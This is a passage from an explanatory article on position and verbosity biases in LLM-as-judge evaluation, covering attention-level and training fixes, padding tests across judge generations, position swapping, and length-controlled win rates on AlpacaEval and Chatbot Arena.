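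When GPT-4o wrote an explanation on RewardBench, its two measures were almost equal, so nearly every shift was close to 0 or 1. On about 8% of the pairs, it was almost certain of one answer and then, when the order was swapped, almost certain of the other. Without an explanation, the average shift was the same but came from smaller shifts on more pairs. Once a judge has written that one answer is better, its verdict follows from that statement, and any earlier doubt disappears from the probabilities.

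Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders can still make use of that uncertainty. With this averaging, GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench without an explanation (90.5%) than with one (88.6%). However, when the small judges had to name a winner, they were usually less accurate without an explanation. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 74.2% to 68.6%.

Intermediate comparisons had a clearer benefit when GPT-4o ranked seven answers at once. Asking it to compare the answers in pairs before writing the list reduced the correlation between an answer's position and its rank from 0.118 to 0.092. However, the direct ranking agreed better with the reference labels (86.1% against 82.2%). GPT-4o had produced those labels itself in separate pairwise comparisons, but the direct ranking was also more accurate on two benchmarks with other labels.

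These results are compatible with the large effect of reasoning on GPT-5.6. The explanations were short and came from 2024 models, whereas a reasoning model can check a calculation, find an error and revise its judgment before giving a verdict.

### Verdicts without any text

Unlike models that reason at length, typed decision models write nothing before the verdict. The eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had an excess of 8 to 24 points in the position test, with the highest figure for Tev1, a model with 4 billion parameters. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, can be compared with the language model they are derived from, Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of only 6 points.

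Four things change along with the conversion, and the experiment could not separate them:

- the extra training that teaches the model to make decisions,
- the typed form of the request,
- the missing explanation,
- the way the software obtains the verdict, from a probability instead of from text.

The layout of the request is probably not the main cause. Lukassen and colleagues tried the same text in three layouts, and each model's average excess over all the bias tests changed by at most 4.1 points. But all three layouts were typed requests, so the typed form itself could still have an effect.

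Lower accuracy cannot explain the difference either. Clef, whose excess was 14 points, matched the datasets' labels on 75% of the original prompts, and Qwen matched them on 72%.

These figures may overstate how much bias the conversion added. A swap changed about as many of Qwen's verdicts as of Clef's, and Qwen's excess is lower only because Qwen also changes verdicts when the same order is repeated. On a close pair, Qwen may write a different explanation each time and so reach a different verdict by chance. Clef always gives the same verdict for the same order, so any preference for a position is fully visible. Part of the bias that looks new may therefore have existed before the conversion, hidden by randomness.

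The case is even weaker for Perplexity Decider, whose excess was about 8 points. If chance and order act independently, Qwen's 6 points correspond to a true effect of about 7. These figures give no good reason to think Perplexity Decider is more sensitive to order than Qwen.

The JudgeBench results in Subramanian suggest that a lack of reasoning is an important cause of order effects. The 14 typed decision models flipped on 7.7% to 38.6% of the pairs. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had to answer immediately, they flipped on 9.7% and 29.3%, which is within that range. Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning flipped more often than Kev, a decision model of the same size from the same model family. Language models lose much of their advantage over decision models when they cannot write anything before the verdict.

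Training matters as well. Perplexity Decider Flash and Kev have the same base family and nearly the same size, but flipped on 23.1% and 38.6% of the pairs. The 27B versions of Perplexity Decider and Clef flipped on 7.7% and 21.1%. Size alone did not reliably predict the flip rate. Kev's rate stayed at 38–39% as the model grew, and the 35-billion-parameter DReX v2.0 flipped more often than the 9-billion-parameter DReX v1.5 (28.9% against 18.0%), even though it was more accurate. Accuracy does not determine the flip rate either, since a model called d1 was within 0.2 points of DReX v2.0's accuracy but flipped about half as often.

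Bias can also shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. In the position test and three others, the typical decision model in Lukassen and colleagues kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. Its verdict flipped on about as many. Across most of the bias tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. As in the threshold model, changing the prompt shifts many judgments but reverses mainly the close ones.

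### How the architecture makes order matter

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from other tokens through a step called attention. For one layer, Wang and colleagues write this step as

H = (softmax(QKᵀ / √d) ⊙ M) V

Each token has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), and d is the length of a query. H contains the tokens' new representations, each of which is a weighted sum of values. The better a token's query matches another token's key, the more weight the other token's value gets. M is a mask that sets some of these weights to zero.

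Order affects a transformer judge through the causal mask and the position encoding. The mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, so the judge can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The position encoding changes the queries and keys according to each token's position. The transformer's other operations treat a token the same way wherever it appears.

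Wang and colleagues propose that the attention mask tends to favor content that came early, because later tokens can build on it, while the most common position encoding favors content close to where the model writes its answer. They tested this by giving Llama-3 models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and blocking attention between the documents. The results generally agreed with their hypothesis.

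This explains how a judge can be sensitive to order, but not which answer it will prefer. The Qwen-1.5 judges all read from left to right, but the smallest favored the second answer and the largest favored the first. The leading judges of 2026 barely reacted to order in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, and nobody has suggested that they stopped reading from left to right. So what a model learns must determine how strongly order affects its judgments and which position it favors.

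### Removing order from the computation

Wang and colleagues' PINE method makes the verdict independent of the order without new training, by changing the attention step in three ways.

1. Each answer's tokens may attend to the whole of the other answer. Within an answer, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, so that the text keeps its word order.
2. The positions in the prompt no longer count. When the tokens of one answer look at the rest of the prompt, the model treats that answer as the last one.
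3. When a token after the answers, such as the start of the verdict, looks back at them, PINE places the more important answer closer. It measures importance by how well queries and keys match before position encoding, averaged over the answer's length.

Averaging the matches is essential for a judge. When Wang and colleagues summed them instead in early experiments, the position bias turned into a length bias, because a longer answer has more tokens to add up.

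The proof that answer order no longer matters goes layer by layer. Each token's initial representation does not depend on the order. If a layer's input does not depend on it, then neither do the importance scores, the new positions or the layer's output. So if PINE operates in every layer, the final output is the same for both orders.

A simpler way to treat both answers equally is to block attention between them and give them the same positions. This worked much worse than PINE, scoring 56.5% against PINE's 73.4% with Llama-3 8B on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. A judge apparently needs attention between the answers to compare them well.

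PINE's reported gains are largest on the same reasoning pairs. Compared with ordinary judging in a random order, accuracy rose by 8.1 points for Llama-3 8B, 8.7 for Llama-3 70B and 8.2 for Qwen-1.5 110B. Llama-3 70B reached 87.6%, slightly above GPT-4o's 86.6%. Across all of RewardBench, eight of nine models improved, mostly by 1 to 3 points.

The random-order baseline makes some of these gains look too large. Each pair appears in one of its two possible orders, so accuracy should be close to the average accuracy for the two fixed orders. On the reasoning pairs, Llama-3 8B scored 80.3% and 66.0% in the two fixed orders, an average of 73.2%, but 65.3% in the random order. The paper does not explain the difference. Measured against the average of the two fixed orders, PINE's mean gain on the reasoning pairs is 3.6 points instead of 7.1, and Llama-3 8B gains almost nothing.

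PINE roughly doubles the time a judgment takes, as does asking an ordinary judge in both orders. In the paper's comparison of the two methods, PINE was 4 to 5 points more accurate on the reasoning pairs for the two judges tested, but less than one point more accurate over all of RewardBench. PINE also requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial judges cannot apply it themselves.

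### Training on both orders

Developers can also train the model to give the same verdict in both orders, without changing its architecture. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The method extends GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely.

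Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated prompts. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and responds four times to each order. All four responses earn +1 when the better answer comes first, and all four earn −1 when it comes second. Within each prompt, every response has the average reward, so the judge learns nothing from the pair. The new method averages the rewards of all eight responses together. That average is zero, so training discourages the four wrong verdicts and encourages the four right ones.

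The method also adds a reward for consistency. Leaving out small terms for length and format, a response earns

r = r_acc + λ · r_con

where r_acc is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, r_con is +1 if the matching response in the other order prefers the same answer and −1 if it does not, and λ sets the weight of consistency.

Averaged over the two orders, the judge's reward is 1 + λ if it is right in both, −λ if it is right in only one, and −1 + λ if it is wrong in both. If λ is above 0.5, training therefore rewards the judge more for being wrong in both orders than for being right in one. A lower flip rate after such training does not by itself show that the judge has improved. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also report how often the judge is right in both orders, a measure that does not rise when a judge becomes consistently wrong.

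Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and questions from MMLU's training set, then tested on seven other sets of questions and answer pairs, including MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The trained models depended much less on the order of the answers and kept their overall accuracy. The training method did better than ordinary GRPO and several ways of correcting a model's probabilities afterwards.

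Since the architecture and parameter count do not change, this is direct evidence that training alone can reduce order effects. It fits the earlier case of Vicuna-13B, which became much more consistent after training on ordinary votes. But the experiments cover only open models of at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders do not have the leading judges' training data, so they cannot tell whether those judges became steadier because they trained on swapped pairs or because they became better at telling answers apart.

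## Has the preference for longer answers shrunk, or changed direction?

The preference has changed direction for padding that only repeats what an answer already says. GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses an answer more often when it is padded this way, while all five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested choose it less often. Two other 2026 papers seem to conflict with this result and with each other. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, and concluded that verbosity bias had become much smaller. *Judging the Judges*, the paper on reducing bias, reported that several judges strongly preferred longer answers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies computed their scores and what kind of text they added.

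### Opposite results for the same judges

Five judges appear in both the correlation study and the paper on reducing bias. The table lists their correlations beside their padding scores, which are positive when a judge prefers the longer answer.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict | Padding score, minimal prompt | Padding score, step by step | Padding score, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
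| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Norman and colleagues measured the correlations on MT-Bench, using one prompt template for all judges. Of the 21 judges, GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation (0.0103), followed by Mixtral 8x22B (0.0084) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.0067). The other 18 had correlations below 0.005. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend giving verbosity bias less prominence when validating judges with standard pairwise prompts, though they warn against generalizing beyond their template.

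The padding scores come from 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each and then a version with more detail but no new facts. The short answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The minimal prompt asks only for a verdict (A, B or tie) with reasons. The second prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined prompt adds five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. If its two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie.

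Although *Judging the Judges* appeared in April 2026, its tests ran from April to June 2025. Its results therefore describe judges from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

### What a correlation near zero can mean

The correlation, as Norman and colleagues define it, does not have to be zero. But, as the earlier example showed, their definition does not specify whether lengths and verdicts were coded the same way, and a mismatch would bring the correlation close to zero whatever the judge prefers.

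The size of the 21 values can be compared with what chance would produce. Even if a perfectly consistent judge ignored length, its verdicts would correlate slightly with length by accident, typically by about 1/√N in size over N pairs. Showing each pair a second time in the other order, as Norman and colleagues did, would not reduce this, because the judge would give the same verdict again. For the 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, the typical size is 0.02.

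If the coding did not match, all pairs would cancel out except those on which the judge changed its verdict. The typical correlation would then be about √(F/N), where F is the flip rate. The average flip rate on MT-Bench is 10%, which gives 0.006, or somewhat less if some verdicts changed between a win and a tie. The reported correlations are typically about 0.004.

The reported values therefore look more like cancellation than indifference to length. They do not prove cancellation, because the judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so a near-zero result that arose by chance could recur across many judges. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would settle the question.

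Even a correctly computed correlation of zero would not show that a judge ignores length. If the better answers on MT-Bench tend to be longer, a judge with a correlation of zero is marking longer answers down.

The claim of a decline is also weakly supported because Norman and colleagues compare their correlations with a different statistic, the 20–40% of variance that studies from 2023 attributed to style and length. The oldest judge they tested dates only from April 2024. The correlation is nearly the same for GPT-4o, from May 2024 (0.0031), and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026 (0.0034).

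### How strongly did the 2025 judges prefer padding?

The padding scores exaggerate the preference for length because they include the 16 misfiled pairs, in which the intended expansion was the shorter text. Counting only the 34 proper expansions lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from +0.40 to +0.12 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to −0.65, as calculated earlier.

Similar arithmetic sets limits for the other three judges. Llama's score of +0.44 is a total of +22 over 50 pairs. The 16 misfiled pairs can contribute at most +16, so the 34 proper expansions must contribute at least +6, or +0.18 per pair. The first version of the paper, which reversed the sign of the misfiled pairs, gave all five judges a negative score, so Llama's total on the proper expansions must be below +11, or about +0.32 per pair.

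| Judge | Score on all 50 pairs | Score on the 34 proper expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.18 to +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.53 to −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.65 |

(Minimal prompt. The right-hand column assumes that both versions of the paper scored the same verdicts.)

On these figures, Llama moderately preferred padded answers and Claude strongly preferred the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.12 may not reflect length, because the longer answer came first in all 34 pairs and a slight preference for the first answer would produce the same score. Position probably doesn't explain Llama's preference, because its score rose to +0.56 with the combined prompt, which used both orders. That score implies at least +0.35 on the proper expansions.

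Changing the prompt shifted some judges' scores as much as changing the judge did. GPT-4o went from −0.04 with the minimal prompt to +0.26 when it had to analyze the answers step by step, and Claude went from −0.12 to +0.06. *Judging the Judges* suggests that longer prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. The 16 misfiled pairs could account for GPT-4o's whole change if reading more closely made it notice what the shortened versions had lost. Part of Claude's change may come from calling fewer ties. On MT-Bench, it called 24% of pairs a tie with the minimal prompt and 4% with the step-by-step prompt, so some of its neutral verdicts on padded pairs may have become preferences for one answer.

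Verbosity bias did not reliably rise or fall as agreement with people increased. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with the MT-Bench experts from 58.0% to 69.5% and its padding score by 0.26. GPT-4o's padding score rose by 0.32, but its agreement hardly changed (65.0% to 65.7%).

### The 2026 judges mark padding down

Each pair from *Judging the Judges* contains a padded answer and its original. Lukassen and colleagues used the CALM questions on mathematics and science, which pair a clear answer with a correct but badly written one of roughly equal length. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of the two with phrases that were relevant to the topic "but semantically redundant".

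The clear answer to the question about the price of a pen grows from 41 words to 79 in this way. The padded version contains the same sums but adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "it can be firmly concluded".

| Judge | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded | Excess, worse answer padded | Excess, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
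| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 16 (12 to 19) | 7 (4 to 10) |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 2 (0 to 3) | 4 (2 to 6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 3 (1 to 5) | 19 (15 to 22) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 1 (0 to 3) | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 1 (0 to 3) | 13 (10 to 16) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% | 0 (−1 to 1) | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% | 1 (−1 to 2) | 17 (14 to 21) |

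(Excess in percentage points, with 95% intervals.)

The 2026 judges appear to have almost no verbosity bias when the worse answer is padded, but all five exceed the paper's 5-point threshold for a bias when the better answer is padded. GPT-4o, which falls between the generations, lost a little accuracy whichever answer was padded, so it had no steady preference for longer or shorter answers.

Built-in reasoning does not explain the penalty for padding. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned at low effort and the other three judges had reasoning switched off, but both groups marked padding down by similar amounts.

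Every prompt included the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," so the experiment cannot show how the judges would behave without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding despite this instruction. A newer judge that follows instructions better should be neutral, unless it interprets the sentence as a hint that wordiness is a fault. The prompt also listed depth and level of detail among the criteria, which if anything should have helped the longer answer.

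To change its verdict, a judge had to prefer a badly written answer to a clear but repetitive one. One of the bad answers, about a visit to the zoo, describes a longer walk as "an elongated duration of ambulation". This makes the penalty look severe, but the judges tended to switch on the same items. When one 2026 judge changed its verdict after the better answer was padded, another did so 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. Some of the rewrites therefore probably harmed the answer more than others.

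### Why the padding tests disagree

One difference is the kind of text added. CALM's padding repeats steps in solutions to problems with a definite answer, where repetition adds little. The expansions in *Judging the Judges* add detail to answers on topics that include creative writing, where elaboration can improve the result even if it adds no facts. A judge could reasonably reward one kind of addition and penalize the other.

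The two padding tests also used different judges, except for GPT-4o, whose results roughly agree. It leaned at least slightly toward the shorter version in the 2025 test with the minimal prompt, and it reacted weakly to padding in the 2026 test. So the two tests don't necessarily contradict each other about any one judge. Claude Sonnet 4's preference against padding in 2025 also matches that of the newer Claude models. The largest remaining contrast is between Llama 3.3 70B, which favored the expansions, and the 2026 judges, none of which is a Llama model.

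An answer with headings and lists may also be longer, so a judge that usually picks longer answers on a benchmark may be responding partly to their formatting. *Judging the Judges* tested formatting separately by giving judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. On a scale from −1 to +1, where positive scores favor markdown, four of the five judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges.

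### Judges that dislike padding still reward completeness

The cut-off answers in *Judging the Judges* show whether a judge marks an answer down merely for being long. Each of the 25 pairs contains a full answer and the same answer cut off at the end of a sentence, about 40% of the way through. The full answers average 485 words. The table shows how often each judge chose the full answer.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step by step | Combined prompt |
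|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 96% |

The full answer always came first in these pairs, so a bias toward the first position could have inflated the results for the first two prompts. The combined prompt avoids this problem because a judge had to choose the full answer in both orders to count as correct. All five judges did so at least 88% of the time.

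With the minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored the shorter text when the extra words were filler, but chose the longer text in all 25 pairs where the extra words completed the answer. A general preference for shorter text would have lowered its score on those pairs. *Judging the Judges* says that Llama and the two Gemini judges favor length regardless of quality, but high scores on the cut-off answers cannot establish this, because the longer answer in those pairs is also the better one.

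Lukassen and colleagues did not test cut-off answers, so their results show only that the 2026 judges penalize redundant text, not that they prefer short answers in general. The pairs are also easy, because cutting more than half of an answer removes whole parts of it. A judge that notices such a loss might still undervalue one useful extra paragraph.

### Longer answers still win in speech

Tests of models that judge speech provide evidence on ordinary answers without formatting. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested large audio models, which take recordings as input and reply in text. They turned Chatbot Arena conversations into synthetic speech and kept people's votes on the written versions. To test for verbosity bias, they selected pairs that voters had called a tie and in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other.

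All the audio judges preferred the longer answer more often than the shorter one (p < 0.01). Layout cannot explain this, because a listener doesn't hear headings or bullet points.

The test compares the judges with the voters, who may themselves have preferred longer answers. If they did, a shorter answer that earned a tie must have been better in some other way, and the judges gave length even more weight than the voters did. Some of the longer answers in these ties may also have been slightly better, but not by enough for a voter to choose them, and a judge that detected the difference would appear biased. Nobody padded these answers, so the extra words could contain useful information.

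The bias had little effect on the ranking of systems. Even with a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the bias mainly affects close pairs, and ties make up only about 20% of the data. The second is that no system consistently gave the longer answers, which would not hold for a benchmark that included one unusually wordy system.

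### Size, generation and direction

Size does not predict how a judge reacts to padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the excess was 17 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 14 for the more expensive Claude Sonnet 5.5, with overlapping intervals. Typed decision models vary more. Padding the better answer lowered its share of verdicts by 9 points for Kev, a 4-billion-parameter model, and raised it by 5 for Clef Flash, a 9-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family. The share fell by 10 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but by only 6 for Clef and 1 for Perplexity Decider, which are both built on it. The decision models write no explanation, so they cannot point out that an answer repeats itself, but their training differs too.

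Generation matters more, although the bias did not decline steadily. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the largest drop in accuracy caused by padding was 14 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The first two results alone would suggest that verbosity bias was disappearing, as GPT-4's success on the repeated lists did in 2023. All three models come from one company, and no older judge from another company was tested the same way.

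The direction of the preference depends on what the extra words contain. All five 2026 judges, which come from four companies, marked down redundant text in mathematics and science answers. The judges tested in 2025 differed in how they scored added detail, and the audio judges favored longer answers to ordinary questions. None of these studies tested the 2026 judges on answers with useful extra detail, so we don't know whether those judges mark down length in general or only redundancy.

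An inability to tell the answers apart is unlikely to explain this dislike. Before padding, the 2026 judges chose the better answer 94% to 98% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points when that answer was made repetitive. The judges may have learned to penalize wordiness, as some newer reward models do, or the padding may have made the clear answer worse than the badly written one. Only human ratings of the padded answers could distinguish between these explanations, and Lukassen and colleagues did not collect any.

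## What do position swapping and length-controlled win rates correct?

Position swapping keeps a judge's position bias from favouring either model on average, but it cannot show which answer was better when the order decided the verdict. A length-controlled win rate removes the part of a judge's preference that a regression links to length. That part can include a preference for useful content as well as for padding. If the judge dislikes long answers, the same correction raises the scores of wordy models.

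### Three ways to balance the order

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies for position bias in 2023. The more cautious one is to show the judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if it prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. The other, which suits users with many pairs, is to show each pair once in a random order. If the judge gives probabilities, a third option is to average the probability it assigns to an answer in the two orders.

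Suppose a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's on 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the model's answer both times on 42 questions and the baseline's both times on 28. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Method | Judgments needed | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer always first | 100 | 72% |
| Random order | 100 | 57% on average, give or take 3 points |
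| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 200 | 42 wins, 28 losses, 30 ties |

If a tie counts as half a win, the last method also gives 57%, so both methods remove the 15 points that the model gained from always having its answer shown first.

Random order adds some noise, because chance decides which model benefits on the 30 unstable questions. With 805 questions, the number in AlpacaEval, this noise falls to about 1 point. Judging each question in both orders removes it but doubles the cost, and the money may be better spent on more questions. In this example, judging 1,610 questions once each gives a standard error (the typical error from using a sample of questions) of 1.2 points, while judging 805 questions in both orders takes the same number of judgments and gives 1.5 points.

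In preference training, showing the judge each pair in one random order would leave 30 of the 100 labels to chance. Asking in both orders identifies those pairs, so developers can drop them. But most of the dropped pairs would be close in quality, so the trained model would learn less about small differences.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to make the judge more consistent by adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompt cost four times as much. They kept the ordinary prompt for their main experiments, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

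### What swapping leaves behind

If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, we can't tell from its choices which answer is better. Brocai and Becker treat such a pair as a tie, too close to score. But a strong position bias can also hide a difference in quality that the judge did detect.

The model by Liu and colleagues shows how this happens. For two answers of equal length, let Δ be the judge's preference for answer A based on quality, γ(s_A − s_B), and let b be its pull towards the first position, β_pos. The probability that the judge picks A is σ(Δ + b) when A comes first and σ(Δ − b) when A comes second. The average is

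p̄ = [σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)] / 2

If the answers are equally good, Δ is zero and the average is 50% for any b, so neither answer benefits from its position. If A is better, with Δ = 1, the average is 73% for a judge without position bias, 69% for b = 1 and 55% for b = 3. Swapping therefore turns a bias for one position into a bias towards 50%. A better model still averages above 50%, but its lead shrinks and takes more questions to detect.

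Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would avoid this in the model, since (Δ + b) and (Δ − b) average to Δ. This requires the judge to report reliable probabilities and to have equally strong position bias in both orders.

Lukassen and colleagues ran eight typed decision models on the 439 pairs of the position test and averaged each model's probabilities over the two answer orders. Averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, with a mean gain of 1.7, and only the largest gain, for Tev1, was statistically distinguishable from zero. On about 17% of pairs, the models changed their choice when the order was swapped. A single order should be right on about half of those pairs, so the mean gain implies that averaging was right on roughly 60% of them. The probabilities on those pairs therefore contained a little information about quality.

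Position swapping does not affect verbosity bias. The longer answer is longer in both orders, so a judge that always prefers it will give consistent verdicts.

### The length-controlled win rate, term by term

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. As the judge, it received the two answers in random order and gave the probability that the tested model's answer was better.

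For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression predicts the judge's preference as

P(m wins) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len_m − len_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · κ_x )

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in overall strength between the two models.

In the length term, len_m and len_b are the lengths of the model's and the baseline's answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them across instructions. Tanh keeps the term between −1 and 1 and flattens large differences. The term is 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer and 0.995 when it is three standard deviations longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length when the judge compares this model with the baseline.

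In the instruction term, κ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much the model's chances of winning depend on that difficulty. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all models together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the scores of the others. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

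length-controlled win rate = 100 · mean over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · κ_x )

A length-controlled win rate behaves like an ordinary win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 60% against a baseline, the baseline scores 40% against it.

Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.6 and instruction difficulty plays no role. On a question where the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and the model's win probability is σ(0.46), or about 61%, compared with 50% without the length term. If the tested model is slightly weaker, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.3, length alone puts it ahead, and the correction lowers its win probability from 54% to 43%.

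### Results on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
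| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |

(Win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo with the standard prompt.)

The correction worked best for GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral, whose range fell almost to zero. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. On average, the spread relative to each model's win rate fell from about 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining spread may be justified, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something the user needs.

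The ranking also changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models with long answers dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than voters did. The Arena ranking in this comparison still included the voters' own preference for length.

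Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length and predicted the model would do well at equal length. Its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty on large values of φ makes the regression attribute more of the losses to the model, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%. The official version includes this penalty.

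Simpler corrections matched human votes slightly less well. One averages a model's win rate on questions where its answer is longer with its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter. Its correlation with human votes was 0.95, but it was much easier to cheat, since the same trick raised the win rate by 41 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, and it limited the gain from cheating to 4 points.

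### Leaderboards based on human votes

Human voters can also favor long or well-formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, published a version of its ranking that controls for style (LMSYS, 2024). *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists.

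The style regression divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. It fits a single set of style coefficients for all models, whereas the AlpacaEval regression fits a length coefficient for each model.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that the method relies on observed votes, so it can attribute the effect of quality to style. A step-by-step explanation, for example, makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

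Another leaderboard based on human votes came out in 2025. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, its ranking controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, extended its regression to position bias in 2026. In March, it began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favored the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. When Arena began counting the votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the regression. This corrects the ranking without having anyone vote on the same pair twice, but like randomizing the order, it cannot identify which individual votes depended on position.

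### When is the longer answer better?

A preference for longer answers is reasonable if the extra words contain information the user wants. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's quality into two parts. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how hard the text is to predict from the question). "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity.

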